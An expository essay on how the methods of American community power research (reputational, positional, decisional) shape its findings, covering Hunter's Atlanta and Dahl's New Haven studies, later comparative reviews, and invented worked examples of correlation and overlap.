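# How the Measurement Method Shapes Findings About Community Power

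## Three ways to measure who has power in a town

Community power research is the study of who decides public matters in towns and cities. American sociologists and political scientists built the field between the 1950s and the 1970s. It grew so quickly that by 1972 Hawley and Svara had published a guide with abstracts of over 300 articles, according to G. William Domhoff's *Power Structure Research and the Hope for Democracy*. Researchers wanted to know how local democracy works in practice. Voters elect a mayor and a council, but other people may decide whether a highway gets built and through whose neighborhood.

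Researchers cannot observe power directly, so each had to choose an observable indicator of it. Some asked well-informed residents who had influence, some looked up who held the important posts, and some reconstructed public decisions to see who got their way. When reviewers later compared dozens of these town studies, they noticed that studies using the same indicator tended to reach similar conclusions. The argument about why goes back to two books, one on Atlanta and one on New Haven.

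### Hunter in Atlanta

Floyd Hunter came to sociology from social work. He had run a neighborhood club for poor boys in Atlanta until 1948, when his employers fired him for letting Henry Wallace, the Progressive Party's candidate for president, use the agency's building for a speech against segregation. Hunter then went to graduate school and returned to Atlanta for his dissertation, which he published in 1953 as *Community Power Structure*. He wanted to know where policies came from. He wrote that important ones seemed to appear suddenly and that most citizens had no idea who had sponsored them.

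Domhoff, who thinks Hunter got the city right, gives the fullest account of Hunter's procedure in *Atlanta*. Hunter began with lists of prominent people in four fields. He got the names of business leaders from the Chamber of Commerce, government officials from the League of Women Voters, and civic leaders from the Community Council. Newspaper reporters and civic leaders named the figures of local "society". The lists held 175 names in all. Hunter then gave them to a panel of 14 judges who knew the city well, most of them upper-middle-class professionals. According to Scott (2012), in *Studying Power*, the judges had to reduce each list to a "top ten of influence", and Hunter kept the forty people with the most votes. He had therefore fixed the size of the leadership group before the judges voted on who belonged in it.

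Hunter interviewed 27 of the forty. He asked them who the top leaders were, how well they knew the others on the list, and which two issues mattered most to the city. They could name people who were not on the list, and Hunter added the five who received four or more nominations. Domhoff takes this as a sign that the list had not restricted respondents' answers. The judges, however, had chosen no African Americans. Hunter attributed this partly to the exclusion of black residents from power and partly, Scott reports, to informants who could not or would not recognize existing black leaders. He ran a parallel study in the black community, interviewing 34 of its leaders, and also questioned 14 planners and welfare workers.

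The people at the top of the resulting list were mostly owners, senior executives and corporate lawyers of the biggest banks, department stores and other firms. They lived in the same neighborhood, joined the same clubs and sat on one another's boards. They also wanted much the same thing. When asked for the city's two major issues, 23 of 26 named a growth plan from the Central Atlanta Improvement Association, a downtown business group, while Black leaders named schools and housing.

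Hunter also wrote that a new policy usually started among friends at lunch or in a social club. If they liked the idea, they tried it on other businessmen, and then perhaps on one of two private discussion groups, the "49 club" and the "101 club". A committee and a planted background story in the newspaper might follow. The public officially heard of the proposal, often from the Chamber of Commerce, only when everything was in place. The businessmen frequently dropped ideas that looked likely to meet resistance. By Hunter's account, most of the deciding happened before any official voted.

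UNC Press' *Community Power Structure*, the publisher's summary of the book, gives the conclusion readers generally remember: a small, stable group, whose workings were unknown to the public, was responsible for whatever the city did or failed to do. Hunter himself doubted that power in a city of Atlanta's size formed a single pyramid. He wrote of several "crowds", one around the banks and another around the utilities, that led on different matters. This is closer to his later critics' views than the usual summary suggests, although all of these crowds belonged to downtown business.

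Most of the people Hunter interviewed called the chairman of Coca-Cola the most important leader in Atlanta. But when Hunter asked them who would be the best man to head a new policy committee, 21 of the 27 chose the chairman of Georgia Power & Light. Domhoff explains that the Coca-Cola chairman was busy with state and national affairs and left local matters to others. Domhoff may well be right, but the indicator's result still depended on how Hunter worded the question.

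### Dahl in New Haven

Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, was among Hunter's earliest critics. In 1958 he complained that neither Hunter nor the sociologist C. Wright Mills, who had made a similar argument about the whole country, had seriously tried to examine "an array of specific cases". Dahl then studied such cases himself in New Haven, Connecticut, the city of about 160,000 people where he lived, and published the results in *Who Governs?* in 1961.

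Dahl started from lists, much as Hunter had. Domhoff gives the criteria in *Who Really Ruled in Dahl's New Haven?*, a hostile but detailed account. The "social notables" were 231 families that had attended the local debutante ball in 1951, 1958 or 1959. The "economic notables" numbered 238, and a person could qualify by heading a corporation whose property was among the fifty highest assessments in the city, owning property assessed at $250,000 or more, sitting on the boards of three or more sizable firms, or being a director of any New Haven bank. Only 24 people were in both groups.

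Dahl thought a place on these lists showed only that someone might have influence. To find out who used it, he chose three issue areas, or fields of public decisions: urban redevelopment, public schools, and party nominations for office. He picked particular decisions within each, including the creation of a Citizen's Action Commission, the rebuilding of certain streets and squares, eye tests in schools, changes to the education budget, nominations for mayor, and proposals for a new city charter. He and his assistants then used interviews, documents, and direct observation to work out who had proposed each alternative, who had spoken for or against it, when it was changed or rejected, and who had voted for it. *Democracy's Power Structure*, a review of the book in *The New Leader*, describes the core of the research as an attempt to identify every person involved in the three areas.

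The results differed sharply from Hunter's. Many people had started or vetoed proposals, but nearly all had done so in only one area, the one that affected their own work. According to Scott's summary, only elected politicians were central to more than one area. Few of the notables had tried to use their wealth or standing to influence these decisions, and fewer had succeeded. Downtown businesses could often block proposals that hurt them directly, but they seldom proposed anything themselves. The mayor, Richard Lee, and his aides took the initiative. They devised programs and then persuaded business, Yale and the voters to support them.

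Dahl documented large differences among the people of New Haven in money, education, social standing and control over jobs. He called these "dispersed inequalities" because the person with the most of one resource was usually not the person with the most of another. According to *Through a Glass Darkly* (Stone, 2009), wealth, technical expertise and popularity each favored a different part of society, which made it hard for any one group to control everything. Dahl added that citizens could enter active politics fairly easily, and that politicians who wanted their votes had reason to listen to them.

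### The methods defined

Hunter thought of power, roughly, as what people do to move others to act. Dahl proposed in 1957 that one person has power over another to the extent that he can get the other to do what he otherwise would not. These definitions are similar, but the two men disagreed about what evidence to use. The table sets out the three kinds of evidence in use.

| Method | What goes in | What the researcher counts | What comes out |
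|---|---|---|---|
| Reputational | Informants' judgments about who has influence | Nominations for each person | A ranked list of people whom others believe to be powerful |
| Positional | Records of who holds which posts in government, business and civic bodies | Top posts held, and overlaps between organizations | A list of post-holders, often with a map of the ties among them |
| Decisional | Interviews, documents and observation on particular public decisions | Proposals that each person started, changed or blocked | A list of influential people for each issue area |

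In Domhoff's shorthand, the reputational method identifies who stands out, the positional method identifies who sits, and the decisional method identifies who wins.

The reputational method has more than one version. In the simplest, informants name the leaders. Rice (1982), in *Who Rules in Local Communities*, calls this the one-step procedure and contrasts it with a two-step procedure like Hunter's, in which a panel chooses from names already collected. The sociologist Charles Bonjean also had the people on the final list rank the most influential, so that the researcher would not have to set an arbitrary cutoff.

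The standard example of the positional method is Mills's national study, *The Power Elite* (1956). Mills used documents, not informants, to list the holders of top posts in business, government and the armed forces, including the two or three highest posts in each of the hundred or so largest corporations. The researcher has to decide where the top begins, such as whether to include fifty, a hundred or five hundred corporations. Scott, who prefers the positional approach (he calls it structural), concedes that any such boundary is likely to be arbitrary and asks only that the researcher state it clearly and apply it consistently. Dahl's rules for economic notables set the same kind of boundary for a town.

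In practice the methods overlap. Hunter's lists and Dahl's notables both consisted of people in prominent positions. Hunter then gave his names to judges, while Dahl looked for his in the record of decisions.

### Elite findings and pluralist findings

An elite finding is that one small, connected group holds power across most matters. A pluralist finding is that power is divided among groups that differ from one matter to another. These terms need to be kept separate from the names of the methods, because the literature often names a method after its usual finding. Rice notes that writers also call the reputational method "the elitist approach", and he discusses the decisional method under the heading of the pluralist alternative.

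Reviewers who wanted to compare many towns needed finer categories. The sociologist John Walton, in a comparative review of 1966, sorted the published findings into four:

- **Pyramidal**: a single concentrated group leads on most matters.
- **Factional**: at least two lasting factions compete for advantage.
- **Coalitional**: leadership changes with the issue, as interested people and groups combine and separate.
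- **Amorphous**: no persistent pattern of leadership exists.

A pyramidal town is evidence of elite control. The coalitional category fits the pluralist picture, and Dahl's New Haven belongs there most naturally. The other two categories are harder to classify. A town that two entrenched factions fight over has no single elite, but influence there is hardly open to everyone, and an amorphous town may have nobody in charge of anything. A reviewer who groups all non-pyramidal towns together will count both as evidence for pluralism. *Community Power Studies*, an encyclopedia entry on the field, makes the general point that researchers have tended to treat pluralism as the mere absence of control by a small, cohesive elite, which is a much weaker claim than that politics is open and widely inclusive.

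Atlanta is harder to code than its reputation implies. A coder who goes by Hunter's overall conclusion will record "pyramidal", while one who focuses on the separate crowds he described might hesitate. The political scientist Robert Presthus suspected that the quarrel was partly over words. In a remark that Rice quotes, he said that sociologists had found monopoly and called it elitism, while political scientists had found oligopoly and called it by the more flattering name of pluralism.

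### Two studies that differ in everything

Even if both men described what they saw accurately, it is hard to tell why they saw such different things, because the two studies differ in nearly every respect. Hunter was a sociologist and former social worker who had run for Congress as a Progressive; Dahl was a political scientist. Atlanta was a segregated Southern city around 1950, and New Haven was a Northern university town in the late 1950s with keen competition between two parties. Hunter counted nominations and Dahl traced decisions. Any of these differences, or several together, could explain why the conclusions differ. Statisticians call such causes confounded, meaning that they vary together, so the data cannot separate their effects.

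Two towns and two methods allow four possible studies, but the famous pair covers only two of them, Atlanta by reputation and New Haven by decisions. The missing studies would help show whether the method or the town explains the different findings. If a panel of judges in New Haven had named bankers and manufacturers in 1957, while the decisions Dahl studied pointed to the mayor, that would suggest the method was responsible. If the judges had named the mayor and his aides, that would suggest the towns themselves differed. Adding the researcher's discipline as a third factor raises the number of possible studies to eight, of which the pair still covers only two. Rereading the two books cannot supply the other six, though for a long time each side tried to win the argument by attacking the other's book.

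The pattern has five possible explanations. It may be a method artifact, meaning that it comes from the way power was measured and not from power itself. Researchers' disciplines and politics may have influenced both which method they chose and how they read the evidence. The towns may have differed, with business in control of some but not others. Reviewers may have created part of the pattern by misreading or miscoding the studies. Or each method may detect a different kind of power, in which case Hunter and Dahl could both have been right.

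## What the reviews of dozens of town studies found

Comparing Atlanta with New Haven could not show whether the method or the town explained the difference between Hunter's and Dahl's findings, so several researchers in the 1960s turned to the rest of the literature. Given and Mitchell, in a 1971 study of two rural Ohio communities, cite the sociologist Danzger's count of more than 559 studies of community power. Many publications in the field were critiques of other people's methods or dealt with a narrow part of local politics. Reviewers could use only those that reported who held power in a particular town and how the researcher had found out.

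In a comparative review, the reviewer records which method the author of each published study used and what kind of power structure that author reported, then counts how often each method goes with each finding. If a review covered only the two famous books, the method would predict the finding perfectly. John Walton, Claire Gilbert and Michael Aiken each examined how far that pattern held in a much larger set of towns.

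### The association between method and finding

Walton's *Substance and Artifact* (1966) covered 33 studies of 55 communities, according to Given and Mitchell. Its main result was that a study's findings tended to go with its method. In Merelman's summary, in *On the Neo-Elitist Critique of Community Power* (1968), researchers who traced decisions tended to find pluralist situations, and those who collected reputations tended to find elites. Merelman was defending the pluralists against a new round of criticism, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate a pattern that embarrassed both sides.

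Merelman also mentions another possible explanation, that the two groups of researchers had often looked at different arenas. If one person studies votes on the school budget and another asks about the general direction of the city, they may name different people without either being wrong. Citing Walton, Merelman says that this accounts for only part of the association.

Dickens, Lacy and colleagues (1976), in *Interdisciplinary Variations in the Perception of Power*, drew a stronger conclusion from Walton's paper. They cite it for the view that power studies appear to produce "an artifact of method", meaning that a method will probably find its usual pattern however power is really distributed in the town. A cross-tabulation of published studies cannot show this, because it mostly compares towns that some researchers studied by reputation with different towns that other researchers studied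 through decisions. The comparison of Atlanta and New Haven had the same problem. M. Kent Jennings later traced decisions in Atlanta, which provides one rough check. According to Rice, Jennings found pluralism, though the city may have changed between the two studies.

If 33 studies covered 55 communities, some researchers must have studied several towns each, presumably with the same method and the same idea of what an elite looks like. Towns studied by the same team are not independent tests of a method, so the effective sample size for judging the association is closer to 33 than to 55. William Gamson's work on reputation, which Rice describes, covered 54 communities in New England. A reviewer who counted each of those towns separately would have given one investigator about as much weight as all the researchers in Walton's 1966 review combined.

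*Comparative Study of Community Power Research, 1920-1964* (Gilbert, 2008) documents a much larger collection that Gilbert assembled, covering 166 American communities. (2008 is the date of the current edition. The archive first released the data in 1984, and Gilbert had been publishing on them since the 1960s.) For each community, she recorded the main technique of data collection, the model of power the researcher had used, and the power structure. She also recorded how many issues the researcher had studied, how broad they were, how rigorous the theory was, and whether another person could repeat the work. Her sources were census volumes, her own questionnaire, and journal articles by two other researchers.

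These extra items matter because a table of methods and findings alone treats every study as equally good. If most studies that reported an elite looked at one or two issues, while most that reported pluralism looked at five or six, the number of issues could explain much of what appeared to be an effect of the method. Researchers can use Gilbert's file to check for this.

It also helps that her collection begins in 1920, because it includes work by people who could not have been taking sides in the controversy between Hunter and Dahl. Rice credits Hunter, whose book came out in 1953, with the first attempt at the reputational approach in a city, and the controversy came later still. The early start also meant her categories had to cover older community studies that fit neither Hunter's method nor Dahl's very well.

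Gilbert used the same 166 communities more than once. The library catalog EconBiz lists her 1967 publication on trends in community politics, which was based on those communities, her 1968 "quantitative examination of previous research," and a 1971 work on power structures and research bias. A table of findings can be evidence about American towns or about the people who studied them, and it is usually some of both. Dickens and colleagues report that Gilbert's results on the link between method and finding were similar to Aiken's, but they give no coefficient for her.

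According to Dickens and colleagues, Aiken's 1970 review covered 57 studies by sociologists and political scientists. He found a correlation of 0.38 between using only the reputational method and reporting a pyramidal power structure. He also found that sociologists strongly favored using that method alone, which raises the question of whether the researcher's discipline influenced both the choice of method and the finding.

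Walton published an expanded version of his survey the same year in *The Structure of Community Power*, which Aiken edited with Paul Mott. The reviewers were working close together and on much the same material. Any review of this literature written in the late 1960s would have included Atlanta and New Haven, and probably most of the other well-known towns. So although Walton, Gilbert and Aiken all saw the same tendency in the published record, their agreement does not amount to three separate discoveries of it.

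Dickens and colleagues cite a contrary view from the sociologist Terry Clark, who wrote in 1968 that neither a researcher's discipline nor their method is related to what power studies find.

### What a correlation of 0.38 means

A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear association. Aiken's figure of 0.38 appears to relate whether a study used only the reputational method to whether it found a pyramid. A table of 200 invented studies shows what a correlation of 0.38 looks like in the simplest case, where half the studies used only that method and half found a pyramid.

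| Invented example | Pyramidal finding | Any other finding |
|---|---|---|
| Reputational method only | 69 | 31 |
| Any other method or combination | 31 | 69 |

The correlation is the difference between the product of the two cells that fit the pattern (69 × 69) and the product of the two that do not (31 × 31), divided by the square root of the product of the four row and column totals. That gives 3,800 divided by 10,000, or 0.38. Someone who guessed the finding from the method alone would be right 69 times in 100, compared with 50 by tossing a coin. At the same rate, about 39 of Aiken's 57 studies would fit the pattern.

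Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation in one variable that the other accounts for. The square of 0.38 is about 0.14. In the invented table, suppose each study is scored 1 for a pyramid and 0 for anything else. The variance of these scores, a measure of their spread, is 0.25 across all 200 studies. Within each row it is 0.69 × 0.31, or about 0.214, so knowing the method reduces the variance by about 14 percent. The other 86 percent must come from other sources, which could include real differences between towns, the choice of issues, the researcher's judgment and error.

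This figure is a squared correlation. It does not count studies or show causation, so it does not mean that the method produced one finding in seven. It can also make an association look weaker than it is, because two yes-or-no variables can reach a correlation of 1 only if they divide the studies in the same proportions. Suppose that 40 of 60 studies used only the reputational method, that 20 of the 60 found a pyramid, and that all 20 were among the 40. None of the other 20 studies would have found a pyramid, yet the correlation would be only 0.5. Dickens and colleagues give Aiken's coefficient without the counts behind it. If Aiken's studies divided as unevenly as these, 0.38 is much closer to the maximum possible than it sounds.

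Aiken compared studies that relied only on reputation with all other studies, not just with decisional ones. The others would include studies in which researchers asked for nominations and then traced some decisions. If the results of such mixed studies usually fell between those of the two pure methods, a direct comparison of Hunter's method with Dahl's would have shown a stronger association than 0.38. The association might not have been stronger if tracing a few decisions was enough to stop researchers who used nominations from finding a pyramid of power.

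With 57 studies, the correlation of 0.38 is also imprecise. The standard formula gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.13 to 0.58, so method could account for anywhere from 2 percent to a third of the variation in findings. If method and finding were unrelated, a correlation this large would occur in fewer than one sample in 200. Both calculations assume that the studies were a random sample and independent of one another. They were neither, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

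Still, an association of this size is hard to dismiss. A reader in 1970 who learned that a study relied on reputations alone had good reason to expect it to find an elite. But summaries of the field often described a stronger association. Rice quotes the political scientist Murray Stedman as saying there is "a very high relationship" between methodology and findings. Few statisticians would call a correlation of 0.38 very high. In a table with even margins like the one above, a correlation of 0.8 would mean that 90 studies in 100 fit the pattern.

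### Studies that do not fit

Merelman says that not everyone who uses the reputational method reaches elitist conclusions, and that not everyone who traces decisions reaches pluralist ones. He cites *The Rulers and the Ruled* (1964), by Robert Agger, Daniel Goldrich and Bert Swanson, as an example. He then says he will oversimplify by treating a researcher's approach and premises as the same thing. This simplification suited his argument, and it may also help explain how a moderate tendency came to sound like a fixed rule.

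Rice lists Robert Presthus among the researchers who used the decisional approach. But Given and Mitchell say that his study of two small rural communities, like two other studies of small places, reported a coalition of a few influential people who controlled many areas of community life. If both descriptions are right, Presthus traced decisions and found something close to an elite. A careless coder might miss this because of the word "coalition". In Walton's scheme, "coalitional" means that the leaders change with the issue, which is nearly the reverse of a small group controlling many areas.

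One miscoded study would not change the result much. In a table of 57 studies with roughly even margins, moving one study from the cells that fit the pattern to the cells that do not lowers the correlation by about 0.035, so 0.38 would become about 0.35. Five such changes, all in the same direction, would lower it to about 0.2, so the size of the correlation depends on a fairly small number of judgments about what other researchers meant.

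### What kinds of towns had elites

The reviewers looked at the communities as well as the methods. Gilbert's file records the communities' population and growth, income, education, age and ethnic makeup, economic base, type of local government, electoral system and dominant party in local politics. A researcher can use this information to check whether elite findings are more common in certain kinds of town, as well as with a certain method.

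Aiken asked whether the findings predicted anything that towns later did. *Community Structure and Mobilization* (Aiken and Alford, 1968) describes how he took 31 communities from the existing literature and used the published data to sort them into Walton's four categories. He then compared the classifications with the towns' success in obtaining federal money for poverty programs, urban renewal and low-rent housing. The towns where power was more widely diffused had obtained more. Aiken's 1969 paper, *Community Power and Community Mobilization*, adds the Model Cities program and reports a relationship in the same direction.

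The correlations between power structure and these outcomes ranged from 0.16 to 0.43. Aiken and Alford call the relationship relatively weak, and it is, but the highest correlation is slightly larger than the one between method and finding. Federal housing money did not depend on whether a sociologist had asked for nominations or read school board minutes. If the published findings had reflected only the researchers' methods, it would be odd for them to predict how much federal aid a town received. At least some of the variation among findings probably came from differences among the towns.

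This conclusion does not necessarily follow, because city size could explain the same pattern. Aiken and Alford also examined all 676 American cities that had more than 25,000 people in 1960, and found that larger and older cities had secured more poverty money per head, even after they allowed for the form of government and the needs of the population. If researchers who traced decisions tended to choose larger cities, pluralist findings and federal money would go together even if the research method alone had produced those findings. With a sample of only 31 towns, it is hard to separate these explanations.

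Aiken's result also conflicted with an earlier one based on a different indicator of concentrated power. In a 1963 study of urban renewal, Amos Hawley used the proportion of managers, officials and proprietors in the population, reasoning that power is more concentrated where such people are few. Cities with a low proportion had done more urban renewal, so Hawley concluded that concentrated power helped a city to act. Aiken, who relied on published studies of who ran each town, concluded that diffused power helped. Aiken and Alford describe the inconsistency as more apparent than real. Still, the two indicators led to opposite conclusions about the same kind of program, and there is no strong reason to think that the proportion of managers and a researcher's description of a town measure the same thing.

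Other work of the period tied the findings to population and the form of local government. *Community structure and leadership structure*, a comparison of 39 communities, repeated parts of two earlier studies and confirmed that leadership was more decentralized in larger places. This agrees with Given and Mitchell's account of the three studies of small rural communities, which all reported that a few people were in control. The thesis nevertheless concluded that population and similar traits were poor predictors and had received too much attention.

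An index of "reformed" government predicted decentralization better. American reformers had tried to take party politics out of city hall by hiring a professional city manager, removing party labels from the ballot and electing council members citywide instead of by district. In the 39 communities, the more of this program a city had adopted, the less decentralized its leadership was. According to Aiken and Alford, Clark had found the same thing, but the thesis partly repeated Clark's work, so the two results are not fully independent. This research would lead one to expect a pluralist finding in New Haven, where two parties competed hard for the mayor's office, whichever method Dahl had used.

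## How a method can produce its usual finding

If the choice of method caused part of the association Walton, Gilbert and Aiken saw, some step in each method must push results toward that method's usual finding. Critics in both camps claimed to have found such steps in the other side's work. Most of these steps are ordinary choices, such as where to end a list of names or which public decisions to follow, and a researcher can make them all in good faith and still reach the answer colleagues expected.

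### Asking who the leaders are

According to Domhoff, Hunter later compared the reputational method to arriving in an unknown tribal society and asking the people there to take you to their leaders. They will take the visitor to somebody, even if nobody leads them in the sense the visitor means. Rice reports a similar complaint from the political scientists Victor Jones and Herbert Kaufman, who thought Hunter had assumed from the start that an elite existed. Informants could reply that nobody runs the town, but few are likely to when a researcher hands them a list and asks for the top ten. The method will therefore produce a ranked list of leaders even in a town that Walton would call amorphous, meaning one with no lasting pattern of leadership.

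The spread of nominations does give some evidence of whether a town has recognized leaders, because without them the nominations should scatter over many names. Given and Mitchell found a good deal of agreement in Riverview, their invented name for one of the two Ohio communities they studied. Eighteen people answered questions about general influence without being shown a list of names. One person received 13 nominations, five others received between 4 and 10, and nobody else received more than two. A researcher who publishes only the six names leaves out this evidence.

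Agreement means less, though, when the informants all come from the same circles. In each Ohio community, Given and Mitchell asked the county agricultural agent, a government adviser to farmers, to recommend people who knew about local affairs. They chose six to nine of these people as judges and then interviewed most of the people whom at least two judges had named. They used those interviews to decide who counted as influential. The selection therefore began with one official's acquaintances, although the researchers had asked the agent to cover politics, education, religion, agriculture and business. Hunter's panel in Atlanta had a similar limit. He wanted it to represent the city's religions, ages, sexes and ethnic groups as well as business and the professions, but Scott notes that Hunter made no attempt to represent other occupations. His design could not show whether factory workers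 would have named the same forty people as the lawyers did.

In the final round of such a study, the nominees vote on one another. Bankers who meet every week know what other bankers do, so they can unintentionally push one another up the list. Someone with great influence over the schools who never meets a banker may get votes only from people who follow school affairs.

The wording of the question is another difficulty. Raymond Wolfinger, a political scientist and critic of the method, objected that researchers asked about leaders in general and then treated each leader's power as equal on every issue. Nelson Polsby added that people think of whichever issues seem important to them at the time when they answer. Suppose a respondent remembers that a banker led the appeal for a new hospital and names the banker as a top leader. The banker then appears on a list of people who run the town,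 and readers may assume that the banker also has a say over zoning and schools. Aiken and Mott's summary of the criticisms, which Rice reproduces, includes the confusion of status with power.

William D'Antonio and Eugene Erickson defended the method, arguing that it does seem to measure general influence, that its results are highly reliable, and that the critics had not proved their case with evidence. The last point was fair. But reliable results can still be wrong. If everyone in town shares the same mistaken belief about the banker, a second survey will reproduce the mistake.

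Wolfinger also pointed out that a list of leaders does not establish that they form an elite, because they may be enemies. Two party bosses who have fought each other for twenty years would both rank near the top, and a reader who saw only the ranking might take them for partners. To show that an elite exists, a researcher needs separate evidence that the leaders cooperate. Hunter collected such evidence on clubs, boards and policy goals, so this objection is weaker against him than against anyone who stopped at the ranking.

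### Choosing which decisions to trace

A researcher who traces decisions has to pick them first, and there is no complete list of a town's decisions to sample from. Aiken and Mott, again in Rice's account, asked which issues are most essential to a community, what period they should come from, how to sample them, and when an issue becomes a decision. Reconstructing one decision takes many interviews and much reading of documents, so most researchers can study only a few, which makes the selection problem worse. Dahl used three issue areas. Schumaker (1991), in *Critical Pluralism, Democratic Performance, and Community Power*, compared 29 issues in Lawrence, Kansas, which reduces the effect of any single choice, although someone still has to decide what counts as an issue.

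Polsby proposed identifying key issues by how an outcome affects people, how many kinds of resources it distributes and in what amounts, and how drastically it changes the existing distribution. These are sensible tests of importance, but the last one favors change. An arrangement that has benefited the same landowners for thirty years, and that nobody has challenged, alters nothing and so ranks low. Demands suppressed before they become public issues, which later critics called nondecisions, do not enter the sample.

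Scott argues that a researcher cannot tell which decisions matter without first knowing how the town distributes advantages and disadvantages. Otherwise the researcher may study only marginal decisions that the real rulers could safely leave to others. Dahl had accused researchers who start from top positions of circular reasoning, because they were bound to conclude that an elite existed. By Scott's argument, Dahl's own approach is circular in a similar way, since the choice of decisions can determine who appears to rule. This criticism applies better to some of the three areas Dahl studied in New Haven than to others. Party politicians were almost certain to lead in party nominations, but Dahl also included urban redevelopment, which mattered a great deal to downtown business.

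Once researchers have chosen the issues, they count the people who influenced them. In *Who Governs?*, Dahl reserved the word "leaders" for those who successfully initiate or veto proposals. This is a stricter test than attendance at meetings, but it works only when a person's influence has left traces that a researcher can find. Scott warns that if influential people decide issues in private, researchers may never get access to them or even learn who they are.

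Dahl answered that in cities where the rich supposedly ruled in secret, scholars and reporters had found out without much trouble. In New Haven he interviewed fifty prominent citizens who had taken an extensive part in various decisions, and not one hinted at a secret group. Several years of research turned up no other clue to one. This is good evidence against a cabal, but weaker evidence against less dramatic kinds of influence. If a banker tells the mayor over lunch that a project will never get a loan, neither of them would think of this as a conspiracy worth reporting. Dahl had also chosen his witnesses for their part in known decisions, although the question was whether the known record was complete. And here he was relying on what informants believed about who had power, much as Hunter had.

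Still, Dahl had some reason to insist on visible acts. In his 1958 article, *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model*, he complained that people could state the elite hypothesis in a form that was virtually impossible to disprove. If the evidence shows that the mayor made a decision, a believer can always say that somebody stood behind the mayor. A researcher who counts only documented acts makes a claim that others can check, but the count leans toward officials because they sign things, vote in public and appear in the minutes.

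The researcher then has to interpret the count. According to *Neo-Pluralism* (1983), pluralists tend to agree that different elites with little overlap operate in different issue areas. But low overlap doesn't prove that power is dispersed. Dahl pointed out in *Who Governs?* that the leaders in different areas might be different people and yet all come from one social stratum with the same or complementary aims. He therefore asked separately where the leaders came from, whether they agreed, and how they settled their disagreements, none of which can be learned from the overlap alone.

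Low overlap can also occur with very little popular control. In one of the five patterns of leadership Dahl considered, "independent sovereignties", a separate group runs each area and doesn't interfere with the others. He noted that such leaders seldom need to appeal to the public, and he believed New Haven had worked this way before 1953. Under his definition of leaders, only a tiny number of people had much direct influence in any area.

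### Choosing which posts count

The positional method involves fewer judgments, so most of its bias comes from where the researcher draws the boundary. Domhoff redrew Dahl's boundary around the economic leaders of New Haven. He started with the 25 directors of the First New Haven National Bank and followed their other directorships outward. The resulting network included five law firms and 54 of the 69 New Haven banks and corporations listed in a 1959 business directory. It contained 416 people, 97 of whom lived outside the greater New Haven area, while Dahl had counted 238 economic notables.

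Ninety-six of Domhoff's 416 people, or 23 percent, sat on two or more corporate boards. A firm entered this network by sharing a director with another firm, so the procedure guaranteed some overlap. If Domhoff had listed every director of all 69 companies, the share with two or more seats would probably have been lower. A seat on two boards is evidence of ties within business, but membership lists cannot show whether those directors got what they wanted from city government.

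### An invented town

An invented example shows how much these choices can matter. Suppose a researcher studies three issue areas in a town: schools, parks and party nominations. For each area, the researcher lists ten people who started, changed or blocked a proposal. The three lists have 30 entries but only 28 different people, because the mayor and a party chairman each appear on two lists. The overlap is 2 of 28, or 7 percent, and the researcher reports a pluralist finding.

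A colleague then adds two business issues, the rebuilding of downtown and the tax terms for a new factory, each with ten places. Fourteen new people fill these 20 places, and six of them appear in both issues. The overlap across all five issues is now 8 of 42 people, or 19 percent.

| Invented town | First three areas | All five areas | Business issues only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 30 | 50 | 20 |
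| People | 28 | 42 | 14 |
| People in more than one area | 2 (7%) | 8 (19%) | 6 (43%) |
| Places held by the six business leaders | 0 | 12 (24%) | 12 (60%) |
| Places held by the six most active people | 8 (27%) | 12 (24%) | 12 (60%) |

The distribution of power in the town is the same in each column. The first researcher never comes across the six business leaders, but someone who studied only the two business issues would find them in 60 percent of the places and would very likely report an elite.

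For the full set of five areas, the label depends on the rule for turning counts into a finding. If a town has an elite when more than 10 percent of its leaders are active in several areas, adding the colleague's two business issues changes the finding from pluralist to elite. With a threshold of 25 percent, it stays pluralist. Another reasonable measure of concentration is the share of places that the six most active people hold. That share falls from 27 to 24 percent when the two issues are added, so the town looks less concentrated by this measure, though more concentrated by the first.

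The town does not have an elite by the usual definition, because the six lead in only two of the five areas. That is correct, but it would be a poor description of the town for anyone who lives downtown. It would be better to say that a small group largely controls the matters that concern business and takes no part in the rest, since neither "elite" nor "no elite" conveys that.

Even if the same ten people monopolized the business issues, filling all 20 places, the overlap would not rise much. The town would have 38 leaders, of whom 12, or 32 percent, were active in more than one area. The other 26 would appear only once because the researcher had also studied schools, parks and nominations.

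These figures give every issue equal weight. If the business issues involve far more money than the others, the researcher might count each business place three times. The six would then hold 36 of 90 weighted places, or 40 percent, instead of 24 percent. There is no obvious rule for setting the weights, but a researcher who doesn't set them is in effect treating all issues as equally important.

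When leaders act out of public view, this can nearly cancel the effect of adding issues. If four of the six business leaders stay away from public meetings and each sends a different lawyer or employee to speak on each issue, the records show eight deputies in place of four leaders. The researcher counts 46 people in the five areas, only four of whom appear more than once, so the overlap is 9 percent. This is barely above the original 7 percent, although the same six people are making the decisions.

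Whether an overlap of 7 percent is low also depends on what one compares it with. If the names in the three original areas had come at random from a town of 100,000 adults, the expected number of people appearing twice would be about 0.003, so two is several hundred times more than chance would produce. If the names had come at random from a pool of 100 people active in public life, about three would appear more than once, and two would be unremarkable. It may be true both that a narrow set of people takes part in the town's affairs, as the first comparison suggests, and that nobody dominates within this set, as the second suggests.

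### Where the list of names stops

Suppose a third researcher goes to the same invented town and asks 20 informants, mostly from business and the professions, to name its ten top leaders, which produces 200 nominations. The six business leaders receive 16, 15, 14, 12, 11 and 10. The mayor receives 15 and the party chairman 10. Two other people from the business issues receive 9 each, and the school superintendent comes eleventh with 8. The remaining 71 nominations go to 29 other people, who receive between one and seven each. Two of the 42 leaders receive none.

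| Invented list of nominees | Cut at 10 names | Cut at 40 names |
|---|---|---|
| People from the business issues | 8 (80%) | 14 (35%) |
| People active in more than one area | 8 (80%) | 8 (20%) |
| Pairs who know each other | 28 of 45 (62%) | 91 of 780 (12%) |
| Nominations for the last person on the list | 9 | 1 |

The third row of figures is based on the simplifying assumption that all the businesspeople know one another and that no other two people on the list do. The short list looks like a business clique plus two politicians, while the long one looks like a cross-section of everyone who takes part in local affairs. Only one nomination separates the tenth name from the eleventh, so the data give the researcher no reason to stop at ten.

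The longer list also introduces a bias, because it counts a person with one nomination the same as a banker with 16. A researcher can avoid this by reporting shares of the nominations instead of shares of the names. The eight businesspeople in the top ten received 96 of the 200 nominations, or 48 percent, wherever the researcher cuts the list. This figure still depends on who the informants were. If half of them had been teachers and party workers, the superintendent could easily have received more nominations than several of the bankers.

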